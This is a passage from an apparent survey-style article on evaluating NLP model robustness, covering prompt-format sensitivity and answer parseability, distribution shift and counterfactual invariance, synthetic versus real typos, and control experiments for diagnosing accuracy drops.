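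Hua and colleagues checked the judge against three people, who marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Their agreement with the judge was almost perfect on the multiple-choice benchmarks but lower on NarrativeQA (kappa 0.67). The human marks also show changes that the standard deviation does not. Gemma-2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the GPQA questions, so at least one template changed the result on nearly half the GPQA questions.

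### The Format Sensitivity Index

Mehta measured how much of the variation is associated with unreadable answers. The study used seven question-answering tasks, four models and five "wrappers", which are templates placed around the same question and options. The wrappers asked for a plain answer, a JSON object, labelled lines, labelled lines between markers, or reasoning followed by an answer. With 200 questions per task and five runs of each, the study produced 140,000 outputs.

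Let $A_{m,t,f}$ be the accuracy of model $m$ on task $t$ with wrapper $f$, and $P_{m,t,f}$ the parseability. The Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) and the Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) are the ranges over wrappers:

$$\text{FSI}(m,t) = \max_f A_{m,t,f} - \min_f A_{m,t,f}, \qquad \text{PSI}(m,t) = \max_f P_{m,t,f} - \min_f P_{m,t,f}.$$

Mehta also divides the FSI by the model's average accuracy over the wrappers to get a normalized version, nFSI. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

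| Model | FSI | PSI | nFSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 | 2.370 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.554 | 0.743 | 0.926 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.221 | 0.284 | 0.601 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.037 |

For the first three models, parseability varied even more than accuracy. Qwen's answers were about equally parseable with every wrapper, so its small FSI must have causes other than parsing, including random variation between runs.

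Mehta then fitted a regression to the 140 combinations of model, task and wrapper:

$$A_{m,t,f} = \beta P_{m,t,f} + \alpha_m + \gamma_t + \delta_f + \varepsilon.$$

The terms $\alpha_m$, $\gamma_t$ and $\delta_f$ account for the average differences between models, tasks and wrappers. The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.819, so a 10-point rise in parseability was associated with a rise of about 8 points in accuracy. Parseability explained 82% of the variation in accuracy that the other terms did not explain.

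Part of this relationship is automatic, because the program counts every unreadable answer as wrong. If $R$ is the accuracy on readable answers, then $A = P \times R$. If $R$ were 0.82 in every combination, the regression would give $\beta = 0.82$ even if the wrappers had no effect on the model's choice of answer. The regression shows that most of the variation in scores came from readability, but it doesn't show whether the unreadable outputs contained correct answers.

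#### Two problems with the set-up

The first problem is that Mehta stopped every output after 24 tokens, or roughly 18 English words, even with the wrapper that asks for reasoning before the answer. A model that follows this instruction may run out of tokens before it answers, while one that ignores it and answers at once gets full credit. The failure looks like a formatting error by the model, although the tester caused it. The limit probably doesn't explain Phi-4's trouble with JSON, since a short answer and its backticks should fit. Rerunning the test with a limit of several hundred tokens would show how much the 24-token limit affects the scores.

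The other problem is that Mehta padded the prompts with whitespace so that every prompt for a task had the same number of characters, whatever its wrapper. The padding is itself a perturbation, and the shortest wrapper receives the most. A difference between the plain and JSON wrappers could therefore come partly from the padding. When Mehta kept only the cases in which token counts differed by 5% or less, the mean FSI hardly changed (0.394 against 0.391). That makes prompt length an unlikely explanation, but those prompts were padded too, and the study has no control run without padding.

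Mehta describes the scoring program as tolerant of minor differences and says that it takes the first letter from A to E on multiple-choice tasks. It should therefore have found an answer in many of Phi-4's outputs despite the backticks. Perhaps it first required valid JSON, in which case a small fix to the program would have removed much of Phi-4's sensitivity.

### Why typos still matter

Typos still lower the scores of recent models, even if much of the measured sensitivity to prompts is a scoring artifact. These findings are compatible because the studies changed different parts of the prompt. Hua and colleagues rewrote the instructions and left each question intact, whereas Romanou and colleagues edited the question itself and found that typos harmed most models much more than paraphrases did. A reworded instruction still asks for the same thing, but a typo can make part of the question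 harder to recover, so a model can cope with new instructions and still do worse on questions with typos.

Scoring may still exaggerate the effect of typos. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested this by applying the same edits and scoring the answers in two ways. They told four models to answer exam questions with a single letter. One scorer compared the probabilities of the letters at the start of the answer, and the other used a trained classifier to read the model's written answer. The two scorers disagreed on 10.2% of answers for Mistral 7B and 56.8% for Gemma 7B, which often began its answers with the word "Answer:".

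They made four edited versions of each question and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the share of versions that got answer $i$. Entropy is 0 if all four answers agree and 0.81 if one differs from the other three.

| Model | Typos, letter probabilities | Typos, written answer | Option order, letter probabilities | Option order, written answer |
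|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

For Gemma and Llama 2, reading the written answer removed about a third or more of the entropy from typos. For Mistral, which usually began with the letter as instructed, the scorer made almost no difference. An entropy of 0.40 is still considerable, and would result if typos changed one answer in four on half the questions and none on the rest. In this experiment, the scorer accounted for only part of the sensitivity to typos. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the proportions may not hold for current ones.

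*My Answer is C* (2024) also found that letter probabilities often misrepresent what a model writes and are more sensitive to the prompt's format than the written answers are. This matters especially when the model may refuse to answer, because the probabilities always yield a choice.

### What to report

A paper that gives only accuracy leaves readers unable to tell wrong labels from unreadable ones. It should also give parseability and accuracy on the readable answers, for each format. Suppose a model labels 1,000 reviews with two answer formats:

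| Answer format | Readable answers | Correct answers | Accuracy | Accuracy on readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 990 | 890 | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| JSON | 600 | 546 | 54.6% | 91.0% |

The drop of 34.4 points divides exactly into a part due to readability and a part due to wrong labels:

$$A_1 - A_2 = (P_1 - P_2)\,\frac{R_1 + R_2}{2} + (R_1 - R_2)\,\frac{P_1 + P_2}{2}.$$

Here, readability accounts for a loss of 35.3 points, and slightly better labels for a gain of 0.9. This split doesn't show that the labels in the 400 unreadable answers were equally good. The model may have written long, hesitant answers to the hardest reviews, in which case the reviews with readable answers would be unusually easy. Comparing the two formats only on reviews with readable answers in both is fairer, but it still leaves out the hard ones.

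Accuracy on readable answers can be badly misleading when few answers are readable. With the JSON wrapper, the program could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's outputs, and 0.7% of all its outputs were correct, so the model was right on only a quarter of the readable ones. Yet its FSI implies that its accuracy with the best wrapper for each task averaged at least 76%. The readable outputs were evidently a poor sample of what the model could do.

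Testers should therefore save the raw outputs and score them twice, once with a strict program and once with a tolerant one or a model judge. Since the outputs are the same, any difference comes from the scoring. Likelihood scoring can't replace either, because it doesn't score what the model wrote. It also helps to read a sample of outputs by hand, including some that the program accepted, because a program can take a letter from the wrong part of an explanation. Such an output still counts as parsed, and a second flawed program may miss the error too. The paper should state the length limit and how many outputs reached it.

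Which score matters most depends on how people will use the model. A pair of backticks does no harm if a person reads each answer, but a buyer should count an unreadable label as a failure if another program has to read it. For such systems, Mehta recommends constrained decoding, which prevents the model from producing tokens that would break the required format. A buyer who plans to use constrained decoding should also test the model with it, because a score from ordinary prompting includes errors that the finished system wouldn't make.

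## Robustness and distribution shift

If a classifier still does worse on edited reviews than on clean ones after a tester has checked the labels and rescored the outputs, the drop is real. But it may only mean that the edited reviews are unlike the ones the classifier was trained on.

### Three kinds of shift

Let $P(x, y)$ be the probability of a text $x$ with the correct label $y$. It factors in two ways:

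$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

The standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes between training and testing. The examples are for a spam filter.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$, the mix of texts | $P(y \mid x)$ | More people write on phones, so more messages contain typos |
| Label shift | $P(y)$, the share of each label | $P(x \mid y)$ | Spam rises from a fifth of all messages to half |
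| Concept shift | $P(y \mid x)$, the correct label for a given text | Often $P(x)$ | The company decides that newsletters now count as spam |

A perturbation replaces each pair $(x_i, y_i)$ with $(T(x_i), y_i)$. The labels are kept, so the share of each label can't change. If the edit preserves the correct label, the result is a covariate shift. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) treats perturbed text this way, as a simulation of data from a shifted input distribution.

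If an edit reverses a review's meaning but the tester keeps the old label, the test set will contain items like "Kate Winslet is dreadful in this film" labelled "positive". This is formally a concept shift, but it comes from the tester's mistake rather than any change in film reviews. Relabelling the edited reviews makes the test one of covariate shift again, possibly with some label shift.

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) uses a related distinction between semantic features, which help determine the label, and background features, which are the same across labels. Most formatting edits are meant to change only background features, but the mocking capitals in "what a gReAt FiLm" are a semantic feature because they convey the writer's opinion.

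Covariate shift can be hard to correct even though the right answers stay the same. A standard correction weights each training example by $Q(x)/P(x)$, where $P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ is the test distribution, so that examples typical of the test count for more. This works only if the training data contains such examples. If no training text contains anything like "natuee", there is nothing to reweight. Yang and colleagues similarly define an out-of-distribution text as one from a distribution with vocabulary or language outside the range of the training distribution.

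### From a drop in accuracy to a diagnosis

Researchers often read a perturbation result as evidence that a model uses the wrong features. Written out, the argument is:

1. The correct labels are the same after the edit.
2. The model did well on the clean text.
3. The edit is the only difference between the two runs.
4. Therefore, the model relies on features that shouldn't matter.

Premise 1 is false for some edits, as the audits of synonym swaps showed. Premise 2 is needed because a model already close to guessing has no reliable behaviour to explain. Premise 3 is usually true when a program makes the edits and the prompt and scorer stay the same. But even if all three premises are true, they show only that the edit caused the drop, while the conclusion is about what the model had learned beforehand.

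Two simple classifiers show why the last step fails. The word-list classifier adds a point for each favourable word on its list, subtracts one for each unfavourable word, and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. The name classifier was trained on reviews in which Winslet's films did well, and it outputs "positive" whenever the text contains "Winslet".

| Review | Correct label | Word-list classifier | Name classifier |
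|---|---|---|---|
| Kate Winslet is wonderful in this film | positive | positive | positive |
| Kate Winslet is wonderfull in this film | positive | **negative** | positive |
| Kate Winslt is wonderful in this film | positive | positive | **negative** |
| Kate Winslet is dreadful in this film | negative | negative | **positive** |

Each classifier fails on one typo. The word-list classifier has learned no false association and fails only because "wonderfull" is not on its list. A spelling corrector would fix both failures, but the name classifier would then pass the typo test while still labeling the text about the dreadful performance as positive.

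The cause of an accuracy drop is harder to identify in real models. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) describes a task about prices in which replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered a language model's accuracy. The currency is irrelevant to the task, so the model may have been relying on a surface cue. But the original version used values that are frequent in training data, so accuracy may have dropped only because the model was trained on fewer examples with lira.

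One reply is that the distinction doesn't matter, because robustness just means coping with such inputs. I think this is right for the score. If a system misreads an applicant's answer, it doesn't help the applicant that the misspelling was new to the system. People also cope with unfamiliar strings, as Belinkov and Bisk's German reader did. So a model that fails on "wonderfull" has a defect, even if it has learned nothing false.

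Step 4 still fails despite this reply, and the two defects need different fixes. A model that fails on unfamiliar spellings needs a spelling corrector or training data with more varied spelling. The name classifier needs training reviews that criticize Winslet, and more misspelt praise won't help it. The word-list classifier should also work on well-spelled reviews from another website, while the name classifier may fail there even without typos. In their survey, Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish variation in the data from "distorted features" that a model learns from accidental patterns.

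The causes can also combine. If a typo makes "wonderful" unrecognizable to a model, the model may rely on "horror" elsewhere in the review, which "wonderful" would otherwise have outweighed. Retraining on edited text or changing the tokenizer can help separate the causes.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out when passing a perturbation test should help a model in a new setting. Let $Z$ be something that shouldn't influence the prediction, such as the genre of a film when the task is to predict a review's star rating. Let $X(z)$ be the text that the author would have written if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had been the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

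$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

This resembles CheckList's condition $f(T(x)) = f(x)$, but $T$ is a rule for editing an existing text, whereas $X(z)$ is the hypothetical text that the same person would have written under $z$. Changing "Adam Sandler" to "Hugh Grant" in a review only approximates what that reviewer would have written about a romantic comedy.

#### Why the direction of cause matters

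A reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the review, so when the task is to predict star ratings, the label causes the text. The text causes the label when the task is to predict "helpful" votes on a product review, because people vote after reading it.

Suppose that fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror. An invariant classifier ignores the parts of a review that depend on genre and uses the rest, such as the praise. It will still predict higher ratings for romantic comedies on average, because their reviews contain more praise. Among reviews with the same rating, however, its predictions should be unrelated to genre:

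$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y,$$

where $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of" and the bar means "given".

Now suppose the task is to predict helpful votes, and $Z$ is the sentiment of the review. Perhaps people who buy books write cheerful reviews and also vote generously, so cheerful reviews get more votes whatever their quality. In this case the parts of the text that sentiment doesn't affect are unrelated to sentiment overall, and so are an invariant classifier's predictions:

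$$f(X) \perp Z.$$

Using the wrong condition can do harm. Forcing predicted ratings to be unrelated to genre, for example, makes the classifier discard real information about which films people liked. For votes, the condition for ratings applies instead if the association arises from which reviews got into the dataset and the text affected by sentiment adds no further information about votes.

A developer can measure both conditions on ordinary data that records $Z$, without editing any texts. Meeting the condition that applies is necessary but not sufficient for invariance.

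#### What the theorem promises

Veitch and colleagues consider new domains with the same causal relations and the same share of each label, but a different association between $Z$ and $Y$. On another website, for example, horror films might get the higher ratings. They prove that when the label causes the text, the best invariant classifier for the training domain is also the best invariant classifier for the new one.

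When the text causes the label, the theorem requires more assumptions. The association must be purely spurious, meaning that the text affected by $Z$ adds nothing useful once $Z$ is known. If a hidden common cause produces the association, the effects of that cause and of the text on the label must also be additive. Otherwise, the same text might predict many votes in one domain and few in another, and no classifier could learn this from the first domain alone.

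The guarantee compares invariant classifiers only with one another. Enthusiastic customers may write longer, more detailed reviews that readers on any website find more helpful. A classifier that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore this extra detail, so a less invariant one could predict helpfulness better on every website.

#### The experiments

Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one experiment, they attached a meaningless mark to common words in Amazon clothing reviews, changing "the" to "thexxxxx", for example, and made the mark more common in reviews with one label. The label causes the text here, so the condition given $Y$ is the right one. With that penalty, adding or removing the marks changed as few as 1.4% of predictions, and accuracy on ordinary data barely fell. With the other penalty, at least 2.8% of predictions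 changed, and strong versions of it lowered accuracy considerably.

They then used the real sentiment of the reviews as $Z$. One model predicted helpfulness, and another predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. They arranged the training data so that the label matched the sentiment 30% of the time. A model could therefore reach 70% accuracy in training by predicting the opposite of the sentiment, but this rule would score 20% on a test set where the two matched 80% of the time. Models trained without a penalty learned to use the association, and on the helpfulness task their accuracy on that test set fell below chance.

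The right penalty made accuracy vary much less across test sets, but somewhat lowered it on data like the training set. It also made predictions less sensitive to swapping favourable and unfavourable adjectives. On the clothing task, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to these swaps. In a similar experiment on MNLI, where sentence pairs containing "not" are often labelled as contradictions, the condition given $Y$ also worked better.

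These results support the theory, although Veitch and colleagues made the associations unusually strong and had to know the direction of causation. The results also mainly concern the name classifier's problem. If $Z$ is the presence of typos and no training review contains one, $Z$ never varies, so the penalty has nothing to compare. A model can then meet the condition on its training data and still fail on reviews with typos.

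### Effective robustness

A better model usually does better on shifted data too, so accuracy under shift is partly a second measurement of clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, remove this part. They take models trained without any special robustness technique and fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

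$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(A_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

Their example has two models. To calculate $\rho$, I have added invented values for the curve.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Shifted accuracy of ordinary models with the same clean accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 70% | +5 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 82% | −6 points |

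B is slightly more accurate than A on the shifted data, but less accurate than an ordinary model with B's clean accuracy would be. A has the higher effective robustness if ordinary models gain more than one point under shift as their clean accuracy rises from 80% to 90%.

This makes $\rho$ more useful for judging a training technique than for choosing a product, since a buyer with shifted data should still prefer B. A technique can even raise $\rho$ by lowering clean accuracy, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique produces. On one test with neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, meaning that on average they were less accurate on the shifted frames than the original models.

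Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers to see whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones. The natural test was ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of a standard test set, on which people do about as well as on the original. Excluding ordinary models, the correlation between average accuracy on artificially corrupted images and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. For accuracy under adversarial attack, the correlation was −0.05. A few individual corruptions, such as blur, were better predictors, but training on them produced little robustness to new datasets. Training on much more varied data helped a little, but not always.

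Text researchers could use the same measure, but they need enough ordinary models to fit the curve. Brittlebench's eight models are too few to fit one reliably.

### What happens with language tasks

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, a benchmark with five tasks. Each task has one large dataset for training and three from other sources for testing. The classification tasks are sentiment, toxicity and entailment.

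Earlier work on distribution shift often used training and test datasets that were nearly the same. A T5 model trained on Amazon product reviews scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDB film reviews, so the shift did not lower its score. IMDB may have been easier because it has two labels, while the Amazon data has three.

Yuan and colleagues selected datasets that differed from the training data and caused large drops in performance, so the benchmark's average drop doesn't estimate the effect of a typical change of source. Difference in subject matter didn't predict difficulty well. By one embedding measure, the Yelp reviews were less similar to the Amazon reviews than the DynaSent sentences were (49 against 57), but the model scored 89.3% on Yelp and 47.4% on DynaSent. People had written many of the DynaSent sentences to fool a model.

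#### Does clean accuracy predict shifted accuracy?

Yuan and colleagues varied the size of the models, the amount of training and the number of examples, then compared accuracy on the original and shifted datasets. They found three patterns:

- **A straight line.** This held for sentiment and most of the toxicity tests. Shifted accuracy rose more slowly than clean accuracy, so better models had larger drops.
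- **A bent line.** In question answering, shifted scores rose slowly at first and then quickly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn accidental patterns before they learn the task.
- **A V shape.** In entailment, shifted accuracy first fell as clean accuracy rose, then recovered. Their explanation is that models of middling ability learn to detect shared words instead of entailment.

The plotted example of the V shape is ANLI, where accuracy stayed between about 28% and 38%. With three labels, guessing scores about 33%, so the V describes models that could barely do the task. Still, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collects other cases in which accuracy on shifted data falls as clean accuracy rises, including several on entailment. It also cites BERT models that differed only in their random seeds and scored about the same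 on MNLI but very differently on HANS, a test of shortcuts in entailment. Where this happens, a single curve can't serve as the baseline for effective robustness.

BOSS includes AdvCivil, a set of comments from the Civil Comments website that attack programs had edited. Models that did better on the original comments did worse on AdvCivil. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models relied more on accidental patterns as they trained, and that the attacks removed those patterns. This is step 4 of the argument above, but their own results point to another explanation.

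| Model | Civil Comments | AdvCivil |
|---|---|---|
| T0 3B, instructions only | 10.6% | 80.9% |
| LLaMA 7B, with examples | 89.7% | 20.2% |
| GPT-3.5, instructions only | 76.1% | 80.6% |

The scores in the first two rows add up to very nearly 100% in each column. This would happen if T0 labeled nearly every comment toxic, LLaMA labeled nearly every comment harmless, and toxic comments made up about a tenth of Civil Comments and four fifths of AdvCivil. A model that learned to label more comments harmless would then improve on Civil Comments and get worse on AdvCivil, whatever features it used. Label shift could therefore explain much of the negative trend. GPT-3.5 did reasonably well on both datasets, so the trade-off can be avoided.

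#### Training methods and language models

Yuan and colleagues also tested five techniques meant to improve robustness, and none helped consistently. One of them, EDA, trains the model on copies of the texts with random word changes, such as synonym swaps and deletions. The table compares sentiment results for EDA, ordinary training and a prompted language model.

| Model | Amazon | DynaSent | SemEval (tweets) | SST (film reviews) |
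|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, ordinary training | 90.9% | 47.4% | 49.9% | 75.2% |
| T5, trained with EDA | 91.7% | 46.4% | 48.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5, instructions only | 85.6% | 74.5% | 68.3% | 77.0% |

Training on randomly edited reviews did not noticeably improve accuracy on real tweets. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the T5 model in the first row, so differences of one or two points between the T5 rows mean little.

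GPT-3.5 did worse than T5 on Amazon reviews but better on the other three datasets. It isn't clear that this shows robustness to distribution shift. Yuan and colleagues point out that nobody outside the developer knows which public datasets a language model was trained on, and that the only certain shift is to text published after its training data ends.

Later work hasn't resolved this. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) still presents BOSS as a test of natural shifts. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its two benchmark datasets are new to the models it tests. *aiXamine* (2025) creates its "out-of-distribution" test by swapping words and paraphrasing sentences in SST-2, a public dataset. This measures robustness to rewording, which is narrower than the term "out-of-distribution robustness"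 suggests.

### Do artificial typos predict performance on real writing?

A buyer wants to know whether the model that handles artificial typos best will also handle real errors best, while a developer wants to know whether training on artificial typos will help with real ones.

Belinkov and Bisk's BLEU scores for three translation systems trained only on clean text give a little evidence on the buyer's question.

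| System | German, neighbouring-key typos | German, real errors | Czech, neighbouring-key typos | Czech, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 6.40 | 14.02 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
| char2char | 2.96 | 12.68 | 2.88 | 11.42 |
| Nematus | 0.61 | 10.68 | 1.41 | 11.88 |

In German, the systems ranked in the same order on artificial typos as on real errors. In Czech, the order was reversed, so choosing a system by its score on artificial typos would have meant picking the worst one for real errors. Three systems are too few for a general conclusion, and Nematus also had the best score on clean Czech, which may have helped it with the real errors.

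On the developer's question, Belinkov and Bisk retrained charCNN on several kinds of noise. The French results were:

| Training text | Clean test | Neighbouring-key typos | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Neighbouring-key typos | 38.49 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Real errors | 28.77 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Real errors, typos and scrambled words | 36.97 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Training on typos nearly eliminated the model's problems with typos but didn't help with real errors, and training on real errors didn't help with typos. The models had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of error rather than misspelling in general. Even the gain from training on real errors may be partly memorization, because the training and test sets shared some errors drawn from the same list.

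Belinkov and Bisk looked at about 40 of the German errors to see what the artificial noise lacked. About a third were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were omitted letters, which none of their artificial edits produced.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, replied that the artificial noise had been the wrong kind. In training, they left 60% of words clean and applied a random deletion, insertion, substitution or swap to each of the others. On German text with as many real errors as possible, this raised the BLEU score from 12.49 to 23.34, recovering half of the loss from the clean-text score of 34.20. The same training recovered about 28% of the loss in French and 21% in Czech.

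Deletions had the largest effect. Training with deletions alone raised the German score by 4.90 points, while training with substitutions alone lowered it by 0.50. This fits Belinkov and Bisk's finding about missing letters, although the two studies also used different models.

The improvement depended on how many errors the text contained. The German test with the most errors had misspellings in 39% of its words and punctuation marks. When 2.4% were misspelled, the gain was 0.22 points, and the same training lowered the score on clean text by 0.67 points. A developer whose users make only occasional mistakes might gain nothing.

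Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their method on Reddit posts without adding any errors. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. They explain that the posts contain few spelling mistakes and are hard for other reasons, such as new names, borrowed words, emoticons and abbreviations like "catho" for "catholique". So the right mix of artificial typos can stand in for real ones, but typos are only a small part of what makes informal writing different.

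### Typos and spaces in patients' messages

More recently, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) applied simple edits to higher-stakes text in *The Medium is the Message*. They gave four language models, including GPT-4 and a medical model, 61 machine-written summaries of cancer patients with questions from the patients, and 147 health questions from Reddit. Five of their nine edits followed simple rules: typos, extra spaces, all lower case, all capitals and added exclamation marks. The other four changed the patient's gender or tone.

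The models wrote free-form advice. Another language model, Llama-3-8B, then turned each reply into yes-or-no labels, including whether the advice was to manage the problem at home. The models' answers varied from run to run, so Gourabathina and colleagues also sampled several replies to each unedited message and subtracted this variation. The table shows the remainder for advice to manage the problem at home, in percentage points.

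| Edit | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Changed to less care, against the clinicians' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only the messages that clinicians had labeled. All the figures are statistically significant except the 1.0 for typos.

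Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, so improvements in one direction must have roughly offset the additional mistakes in the other, as often happens. For a patient, wrongly staying at home with a serious illness is usually worse than an unnecessary appointment. Typos changed the advice most often, but lower case produced the most mistakes in which patients were wrongly advised to stay at home.

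Extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. The gap may reflect a learned association with gender, because unfamiliar text alone might be expected to affect both groups equally. However, the men and women had different medical problems, some of which may be easier to misjudge.

In a separate experiment, the models had to diagnose 1,333 cases, most of them from a medical exam dataset. Here accuracy did fall when the model read the whole case at once, by 7.0 points with typos and 8.7 with extra spaces. Swapping the patient's gender lowered it by 7.7 points, and all seven edits in this experiment lowered it by 5.2 to 8.7 points. Such similar drops from such different edits are odd, and something common to all the edited runs, such as a difference in how the researchers processed the cases, could account for part of them.

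Abinitha Gourabathina, the lead author, told MIT News that developers often test models on medical exam questions and then use them for quite different tasks, such as judging how serious a case is. The study's Reddit questions are closer to real use than exam questions because real people wrote them, but a program added the typos and extra spaces. The researchers intended these changes to represent messages from patients with little English or little experience of computers, but such messages probably also differ in vocabulary, grammar and what they leave out.

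Gourabathina and colleagues plan to add edits that people have made naturally. Another option is to collect messages that already contain mistakes, have someone correct only the spelling and spacing, and compare a model's advice on the two versions. The errors would then be real and would appear in messages written by the people who made them.

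## Controls that separate the causes of an accuracy drop

Even when the scoring program works, a drop in accuracy on edited text can have at least six causes. Testers can check for each one with a control, which is an extra run or an extra set of human labels that removes one possible cause and affects the others as little as possible.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
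|---|---|---|
| The edit changed the correct label | People relabel the edited texts | Many of the model's "errors" match the new labels |
| The edit destroyed information | People classify the edited texts without seeing the originals | Their accuracy falls too |
| The strings are unfamiliar | Train a second model on edited text as well as clean text | The second model does much better |
| The tokens changed | Normalize the text before classification, for example with a spelling corrector | Accuracy returns to nearly its clean level |
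| The text grew, and the model lost the end of it | Compare versions of equal token length | The drop disappears |
| The edit removed a surface cue | Raise the severity in small steps | The loss comes as soon as the edit reaches the cue, and more edits add little |

Truncation is an easily overlooked cause of accuracy drops. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and programs usually cut off the rest. If typos lengthened a 450-token review at the same rate as Kumar and colleagues' example sentence, it would grow to about 588 tokens and the last 76, where reviewers often put their verdict, would be cut off. A tester can rule out truncation by using only reviews whose original and misspelled versions both fit within the limit.

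The controls overlap in the causes they test. A spelling corrector restores both familiar strings and familiar tokens, and training on edited text may teach a model new spellings or teach it to stop relying on a cue. Raising the severity of the edits is probably the weakest control, because an accuracy drop that levels off early can have several explanations.

Testers can run a control at severity zero by passing the texts through the editing program with every edit switched off. The score should stay the same. This control could show whether the processing itself caused GPT-5's oddly uniform losses in Brittlebench.

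### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gets 920 of 1,000 clean reviews right, but only 800 after a program adds typos. People then relabel the edited reviews and find 50 whose original label is no longer correct.

| Reviews | Correct, clean | Correct, edited | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 920 | 800 | 120 |
| The 50 invalid ones | 46 | 10 | 36 |
| The 950 valid ones | 874 | 790 | 84 |

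The invalid reviews make up 5% of the test but account for 30% of the loss. The tester sets them aside and trains a second model on the original training data plus copies with typos. It gets 855 of the 950 valid edited reviews right, which is 65 more than the original model but 19 fewer than the original model got on clean text. The full loss is then

$$120 = \underbrace{36}_{\text{invalid labels}} + \underbrace{65}_{\text{recovered by exposure}} + \underbrace{19}_{\text{not recovered}}.$$

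The gain of 65 reviews may overstate the benefit of training on typos, since the second model also had more training examples. A third model, trained on the same number of additional clean reviews, would help separate the two effects. If it classified 800 of the edited reviews correctly, only 55 of the 65 would be due to the typos in the training data.

The figure of 19 is also uncertain. If the second model gets 884 of the clean reviews right, its loss from typos is 29, not 19. The difference could also be partly due to chance. By McNemar's test, a difference of 19 is significant at the 5% level only if the two results disagree on fewer than about 94 reviews. Human labels could help explain the rest. If people also do worse on the edited reviews, and mislabel the same ones as the second model, the typos have probably destroyed information.

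The original model still classifies 84 fewer valid reviews correctly when they contain typos, so its users face those errors even though training could have prevented most of them.

### What retraining can and can't show

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned retraining into a general diagnostic method. They took a trained model, continued its training on a small number of edited examples, and tested it again on both clean and edited text. They distinguish three outcomes:

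| Accuracy on edited text | Accuracy on clean text | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to nearly the clean level | Stays the same | The original training data lacked variety |
| Stays low | Stays the same | The model has a more basic weakness |
| Usually rises | Falls | The edited data conflicts with the original data in some way |

The main experiments used two entailment models that predate BERT. Adding "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair lowered both models' accuracy, but 100 training examples closed over 90% of the gap for one of them. Retraining barely reduced the accuracy drop from spelling errors, even for a version of the model that also took individual characters as input.

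Calling this a basic weakness of the model seems premature. Belinkov and Bisk's translation system regained most of the performance it lost to neighbouring-key typos when they trained it on text full of such typos. The task and model were different, but the system was also trained on more typos. A hundred examples can teach a model to ignore a fixed phrase, but they may not be enough for spelling errors, which take a different form in almost every word.

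Retraining can also succeed for the wrong reason. On a set of entailment questions about numbers, 100 examples closed the whole gap for one model, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell substantially. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score over 80% on the number questions. For example, 35% of the second sentences contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled "neutral". The model had probably learned rules like these rather than arithmetic. A tester should therefore check that the edited training data has no such shortcuts and that clean accuracy has not dropped.

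### Human readers and spelling correctors

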